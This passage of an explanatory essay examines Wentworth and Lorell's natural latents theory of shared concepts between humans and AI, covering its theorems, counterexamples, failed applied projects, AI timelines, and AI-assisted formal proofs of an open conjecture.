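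This result is the theory's best support for the hope of finding human concepts inside an AI, because it requires no knowledge of how the AI is built. The converse is less restrictive than it sounds, because it depends on Bob being free to use something as unwieldy as a complete copy of X₁, which few real minds would do. If an AI's latents come from a narrower range, some human concepts that fail the test may still translate.

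### Coins, noise and half a bit

The paper's numerical example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, and the first median is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same median. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first median is 0.058 bits. Almost all of it comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up about 6% of the range and for which the uncertainty is nearly a full bit.

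By the theorem, the bias determines the first median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound halves to 0.058 bits.

The median isn't itself a good natural latent, because it mediates badly. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't explain that.

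With only two flips, there is no exact natural latent. Any quantity that can be computed from either flip alone must be constant, because every combination of heads and tails is possible. But a constant doesn't mediate between the flips, because a first head raises the chance of a second from 1/2 to 2/3. The flips share only about 0.08 bits of information, so a constant is an approximate natural latent, though it carries no information.

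An informative exact natural latent therefore requires some combinations of observations to be impossible, such as one chunk of gas at 10°C beside another at 20°C. Slight noise can break this requirement. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) gives an example in which Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy, except that 1% of the time a fresh random bit replaces the copy. They still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no informative quantity that both can compute with certainty. The theory therefore depends heavily on its approximate version.

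A follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), works out how small the errors can be. It uses the older form of redundancy and a rule that holds for any two parts:

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

I(A; B | C) is the information A gives about B when C is known. The left side adds up the two redundancy errors, and the last term is the mediation error. A perfect mediator makes that term zero, so any information it carries beyond what the parts share becomes redundancy error. For example, a random bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time share 0.531 bits, but any perfect mediator carries at least 0.873 bits, so its redundancy errors add up to at least 0.342 bits.

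This affects the theory's standard example. A second batch of flips doubles Alice's sample and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit more information about it however long the batches are. The redundancy error therefore stays near half a bit. Allowing some mediation error helps, but for strongly correlated, normally distributed measurements, the larger of the two errors still can't fall below about a fifth of a bit. An error of this size is modest for a concept that carries a lot of information, as the bias does when the batches are long, but serious for one that carries only a bit or two.

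### When the agents disagree

The translation theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed that the theorem can fail badly when the two agents' predictions differ. Their example is a cable that carries a million random bits. The output equals the input if the cable works and is unrelated noise if it is broken. Alice is almost sure that it works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰.

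The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. So a KL divergence that is small relative to the size of the system does not in general guarantee that the latents are close.

The example is weaker evidence about ordinary disagreements. Fifty bits is small beside a million, but Alice and Bob are nearly certain of opposite views about the cable. In examples of this kind, a million-bit message needs a gap of at least 20 bits to keep the errors below one bit. One reader doubted that the result was a flaw, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. Another thought a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis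 and weigh the hypotheses against each other.

Wentworth and Lorell considered three remedies. They could measure closeness differently, but they wanted to keep KL divergence because it fits the thermodynamic arguments they hoped to use later. They could define everything relative to one true distribution that both agents are trying to learn. Or they could require latents to be robust to changes of belief. In the cable example, latents built by redrawing each part at random given the others do better. The agents still disagree about the latent's value, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would imply about the message. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound for latents of this type, though it gets worse as the number of parts grows and they called it mediocre.

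A month later they proved a related result in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*. If a latent stays natural when the weights on several hypotheses change, it is natural under each hypothesis separately. This identifies concepts that would still be natural after an agent changed its mind about the hypotheses, but it doesn't show that an AI and a person share such concepts.

### Who chooses the parts

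Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. In an example slightly adapted from a reader's, three large boxes of doughnuts have the same proportion of big doughnuts, but only the first two have the same proportion of chocolate ones. The boxes have no natural latent, because any mediator must include the chocolate proportion that the first two share, and the third box doesn't reveal it. If the parts are only the sizes of the doughnuts in each box, the proportion of big ones is a natural latent. Another reader suggested redefining the parts, but admitted that if people may keep doing this, they can find some natural latent in almost anything.

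Wentworth told the reviewers, and later readers, that physics supplies the division. Causes act locally and sensors sit in particular places, so small regions of space and time are the obvious parts. Jenner was not convinced. Physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. These variables are sensible, but they mix distant regions together. Locality rules out many bizarre divisions and probably works well enough for gases and solid objects, but it is much less clear what the local parts of a legal system or a friendship would be.

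Even with the parts settled, the theorem doesn't predict which natural latents a mind will learn. The uniqueness result applies to one set of parts, and the world contains an enormous number of sets. Soares suspected that any definition loose enough to include windows would let in a great many abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would decide which ones it used. The 2025 paper gives two reasons to expect some convergence. A system with limited room for information should favour small mediators, and one that can't rely on any single input should track redundant information. These arguments are plausible, but they aren't theorems about learning. One reader of the Chan, Lang and Jenner review thought the agenda needed an account of which abstractions a learner can acquire from limited data and computing power.

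### The open conjectures

Wentworth and Lorell made two conjectures in December 2023. The first was that if every part is redrawn at once, each from its distribution given all the others, the redrawn parts together form an approximate natural latent whenever one exists. This would give a recipe for finding natural latents. In a gas, the redrawing would scramble the molecules but keep the temperature. They later proved the conjecture for three or more parts under a stronger form of redundancy, and Wentworth described the case with weaker redundancy as open.

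The other conjecture would recover the maximum-entropy form of the earlier theory. The obvious proof uses the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which requires every combination of values to be possible. Informative natural latents need some combinations to be impossible or nearly so, and the authors did not find a way around this.

A later conjecture is that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors at most some fixed multiple of the original ones. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this conjecture, but the conjecture affects how widely the theorem applies, since stochastic latents are easier to find in data. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof with a multiple of 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in August 2025. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred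 Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report that they spent about 20 hours working through the argument, hoping to improve the bound, and found a fatal flaw instead.

Lorell proved the conjecture a year later with the help of AI models and reported the result on 11 August 2026 in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and Lorell considered it unfit for "even impolite human company". The proof gave a multiple of 1,771. Readers, also using AI, cut this to 96, showed that it can't be lower than 1.948, and extended the result to any number of parts. They also disproved a stricter version in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one.

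The size of the multiple matters in practice. If a stochastic latent's errors total 0.001 bits, a multiple of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most about 0.1 bits. The errors for the bias of Carol's coin total about one bit, so the guarantee allows errors of up to about 96 bits, far more than 1,000 flips reveal about the bias. Lorell's numerical tests suggest the true multiple is close to 2.

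## Attempts to use the theory, and the dispute over progress

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had cleared the main theoretical obstacle, because natural latents, unlike the earlier mathematics, could handle approximation. They turned to the gap between theory and practice, with the idea of building and selling a product so that users' reactions would show whether the theory picked out the concepts people actually have.

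The product was an image editor. When asked to tilt a person's head, an ordinary image generator may also change the background. Wentworth and Lorell tried to find natural latents among the internal variables of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, so that a user could change one thing and leave the rest alone. Other people had built similar tools, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better and make the edits feel more natural.

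They called their method a "speedrun", after the practice of finishing a video game as fast as possible. At every step they tried the easiest and hackiest option. Wentworth thought this would probably fail, but he expected to learn something from the failure. After three or four months the editor did not work very well, and they had learned very little. By December 2024 both considered the project "a pretty major mistake".

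The results were about as good as in Wentworth's earlier test on a small digit-drawing network, though this network was much larger and its pictures far more complicated. Any natural-looking change had been enough in the earlier test, but the editor had to make changes such as moving one person's head, so the same level of control failed this time.

Later in 2024 they spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. A weather model can't follow every gust of wind, so a programmer has to choose quantities that summarize the small-scale motion and write separate code for different scales. Wentworth thought that if natural latents could supply the right summaries automatically, the resulting engine might make today's fluid simulators obsolete. It would also be easier to judge than an image editor, since anyone could compare its output with a slow, detailed simulation. By the end of the year the work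 had produced nothing notable, and the pair had started another project with an image generator. Wentworth said they might write about that project later, but *The Plan − 2025 Update* doesn't mention it.

### How much the failures count against the theory

Wentworth had expected the shortcut to fail even if the theory was right, so its failure gave him little reason to doubt the theory. His account includes no sample edits or measurements, so it is hard for others to tell what went wrong. The pair may have found the wrong variables, divided the pictures into the wrong parts, or found the right variables and changed them badly.

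This defence gets weaker each time it is needed. The Game of Life attempts had already failed when Wentworth warned in 2022 about theory getting too far ahead of practice, and a reader quoted that warning back to him at the end of 2024. He answered that crossing the gap had been about as hard as he expected, and that he worried more about the opposite mistake, because findings about today's networks might not matter for later ones. For instance, developers might move from a model that writes text to one that in effect simulates a whole society talking to itself.

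That is a good reason to test the theory on things other than current networks, but it had not worked on cellular automata or fluids either. The warning sign was stronger in 2024 than in 2022, since 2024 had brought several new theoretical results and no successful application. These failures don't make the theorems false, but they leave open whether the theorems describe the concepts that people and networks use.

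Another reader suggested looking for tests in computational biology and artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations), where researchers have long experience with real or simulated organisms. Wentworth agreed that biology was one of the main places where his tools should apply, but said these fields had little theory of their own. That only partly answers the suggestion, because he lacked tests rather than theory.

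### Images or text

Wentworth and Lorell worked on image generators because they wanted to learn how networks represent the physical world, and pixels are more simply related to that world than words are. If a researcher finds that a language model connects the words "dog" and "human", it is still hard to tell what that implies about actual dogs and people. A similar connection in an image generator might show directly where dogs tend to stand in relation to people. Wentworth called the interpretability field's focus on language models a mistake.

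Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that an image is a messy grid of colours showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle and in one light. A viewer has to recognise a chair in the image before reasoning about it, while a sentence about a chair already identifies the object. Wentworth replied that this recognition step is one of the main things he wants to understand.

Another commenter thought the choice between language and image models made little difference to the questions researchers could currently answer, such as when a network learns separate modules. The commenter reasoned that text and images both reflect the structure of the world, so networks trained on either should follow much the same laws of learning, but agreed that images were better for studying how small patterns build up into people and dogs. A practical argument for language models was that interpretability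 methods often seem to work better on larger and more capable systems, though other commenters doubted this. One proposed trying the theory on oversized image models, if someone would pay for the computing power.

Wentworth's choice makes sense for his own question. But his plan ends with editing a capable AI's goals, and the concepts that matter most for that edit, such as what a user wants, are not visible in a photograph. Even if he succeeded completely with images, he would still have the harder task of finding those concepts in systems that learn largely from text.

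### Lower odds and the next foothold

At the end of 2024 Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%", down from better than even in 2021. He had largely given up hope that alignment researchers would soon settle on shared questions and tools. He thought he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves, with help from fewer people on narrower projects.

Wentworth estimated that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive. Earlier that year, the two had judged that they needed to be another three to four times as productive to be roughly on track, which comes to 9 to 12 times Wentworth's output alone. He thought this was plausible, especially if they could get regular feedback from experiments, which the image editor had been meant to provide. These figures are rough impressions of their own work.

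In the 2025 update, Wentworth described natural latents as "a major foothold", arguably the only rigorous one so far on the core problem. He thought he and Lorell could probably get a little further with them, but their main work was now to find the next foothold, and they didn't know what it would look like.

He also listed what natural latents leave unexplained. They help to identify the information that one part of a system carries about another, but not the form in which a mind or a network should store it. They might pick out pressure, volume and temperature as the variables for a gas without yielding the law that relates them. They don't provide a way to fill in realistic small-scale detail from a large-scale description. Generating a small patch of a system requires a realistic boundary around it, and Wentworth didn't know how to generate that either. He also wanted to know why so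 many technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines.

These gaps help explain the failed projects. To build the editor, the pair had to know how the generator stored its concepts, which the theory doesn't cover. A fluid simulator needs laws of motion for the summary variables, and sometimes a way to restore the detail. On this reading, the theory was incomplete rather than wrong, and the speedrun started too early. The same gaps would block any other attempt to turn the theory into a tool, even a slower one.

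### A small step on a large subject

The sharpest critic of the 2025 update, a commenter, thought the results fell well short of the progress Wentworth had estimated he needed. The commenter compared him to the thinkers Francis Bacon criticized for going straight from a few examples to the most general principles, without working through intermediate ones. In the commenter's view, the theory doesn't distinguish between a particular object, such as one rigid body, and a kind of thing, such as "tree". Linguists treat this distinction as basic. The commenter thought it would be better to study particular words in detail, then groups of similar words, and generalize slowly. The commenter expected the theory to be "probably basically useless", but had not followed it closely since the summer of 2024.

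The objection about objects and kinds has a reasonable answer, which is that one definition can cover both without treating them as the same. The parts that share information can be a single object at different moments, or different members of a kind, such as separate trees. The objection that the theory generalizes too early is harder to answer, because the theory was built on gases and coin flips and has rarely been tested on ordinary words.

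A second critic doubted that a general theory of concepts was anywhere near. The critic argued that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many different ideas. They estimated that the subject already had at least 10,000 contributions of similar or greater weight. When challenged, they explained that they meant 10,000 people in history, and that they might accept a figure of 1,000 but were unlikely to accept 100.

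The first critic strongly disagreed with that figure and ranked Wentworth third among writers on the philosophy of alignment, behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The critic was praising Wentworth's clear thinking about how to approach the problem, and remained unsure whether the mathematics was useful. The second critic also thought Wentworth was very likely in the top ten for understanding of alignment.

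The comparison with economics is a persuasive argument against expecting a complete theory soon. But some of Wentworth's purposes don't require one. A method that reliably translated even a few important concepts between a person and an AI would be valuable, much as a central bank can use a good measure of inflation without a full theory of growth. Natural latents have not yet provided such a method for a real network.

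### When to stop working on theory

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth wrote that he would make a large change of strategy only when about 18 to 24 months remained before dangerously capable AI. He expected to need less than a year to build the best solution he could from what people understood by then, and added the rest as a safety margin. Before that point, he thought even partial progress on basic questions would be worth more than anything else he could do. Ideally, someone else would always be working on an emergency solution.

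The rule depends on knowing roughly when the deadline is and on the final stage fitting into the time allowed. The pair's one attempt at a quick application gives little reason to expect that it would fit. The attempt took three or four months and didn't produce a working editor, and steering a powerful AI would be much harder than moving a head in a picture. The comparison isn't exact, because the emergency version could also use other people's methods.

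The first assumption soon came into doubt. In December 2024 Wentworth thought AI timelines depended on whether reasoning models, perhaps with a better underlying model, would reach "criticality", the ability to improve themselves without human help and across many kinds of task. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before answering. His median guess was that they wouldn't reach criticality and that the excitement was very overblown, though he wasn't very confident. If so, capable enough AI was perhaps 10 years away, and he thought an AI winter, a collapse in enthusiasm and funding, was likely within about a year. If he was wrong, criticality was more like two to three years away. In that case, his own rule would have called for a change of strategy at some point between December 2024 and the middle of 2026.

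He had relied on a similar model of progress before. In the comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he recalled telling a professor in about 2014 that the deep learning boom looked like all the previous ones and would end in another winter. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, then appeared in 2017, and there was no winter. In 2022 he thought human-level AI was about one more transformer-sized advance away. The main way he could see to reach it within five years without such an advance was for people to wire language models together and for the models to grow more intelligent by talking to each other. He gave this only a 5 to 10% chance.

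### The forecast against the record

Evidence from 2025 partly supported his guess about reasoning models. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but this improvement did not extend to tasks like booking a flight or organizing an event. A senior employee at an AI company said this had lengthened their own AGI timeline.

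Evidence published in 2026 counted against his view. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI sped up research engineering about 1.4 times at the start of the year, and about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. In November, the evaluation group METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. OpenAI reported the same month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

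Forecasters also shortened their timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one author moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

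The winter Wentworth expected did not come, and "very overblown" now looks like a poor description of the excitement. These figures don't show that any system has reached criticality in his sense, which is a higher bar. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of those tasks, and people chose the tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean problems and messy real-world work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting. But if the AI Futures Project's date is right, Wentworth's 18-to-24-month threshold has already passed.

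### What people can hand over to AI

Wentworth accepts that if time is short, researchers will have to give much of the work to AI, but he argues that their own understanding will limit how useful this is. His example is a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. A slightly better expert wouldn't help much, but a client who understood geometry would. In the same way, he argues, someone who doesn't understand alignment won't know what to ask an AI for, or how to tell real progress from "slop", work that looks good but has no substance.

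The argument is weakest where a computer can check the answer. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reports that the result had been verified by the time mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke in London the next morning. In software, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimated that AI could succeed about half the time on some easily checked programming jobs that would take a person at least a month, and perhaps several years.

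Lorell's AI-assisted proof about stochastic and deterministic natural latents, which took him about a month, is an even closer test of Wentworth's claim. In *Redux* (2026), he explained that he had not studied the finished proof carefully but could trust it because Lean had verified it. Readers working with AI have since cut the multiple in its error bound from 1,771 to below 7. Lorell, as the client, got what he asked for without following the AI's reasoning, which is a clear exception to the claim.

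It worked because people had already written down exactly what they wanted. One reader had independently formalized the same conjecture in Lean by hand, and confirmed that Lorell's proof applied to that version too. Another extended the theorem to more than two parts and noticed only afterwards that the proof used a weaker form of redundancy than intended. The software had found no error because the proof was correct, and recognizing that it proved the wrong theorem required knowing what the theorem was for. The contributor then proved the right one.

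AI also helped find the right statement to prove, though it worked with definitions that people had supplied. Claude Opus 5 disproved the stricter version, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Its counterexample uses a random bit and a noisy copy of it. The stochastic latent reveals the bit 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. Its redundancy error is tiny, but it mediates slightly better than a constant, so a constant latent doesn't meet the stricter requirement. Any other deterministic latent has at least 100 times the stochastic latent's redundancy error. Claude explained that a stochastic latent, unlike a deterministic one, can switch between two options at random, and it suggested a different strengthening that avoided the problem.

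Opinions differ on how much the theorem matters. In August 2025, before they knew their proof was flawed, Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents. They planned to search data for sets of three variables in which each mediates between the other two, and then compute the deterministic latent that ties them together. A year later, one of the people improving the AI proof didn't think the theorem was particularly important to the wider agenda.

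Lorell intends to keep using AI in the research, and it may make him and Wentworth somewhat more productive, as they wanted in 2024. So far, AI has helped most with a conjecture they had already stated. Since 2025, their main task has been to find where they can next make progress, and they don't yet have a conjecture for AI to work on there.
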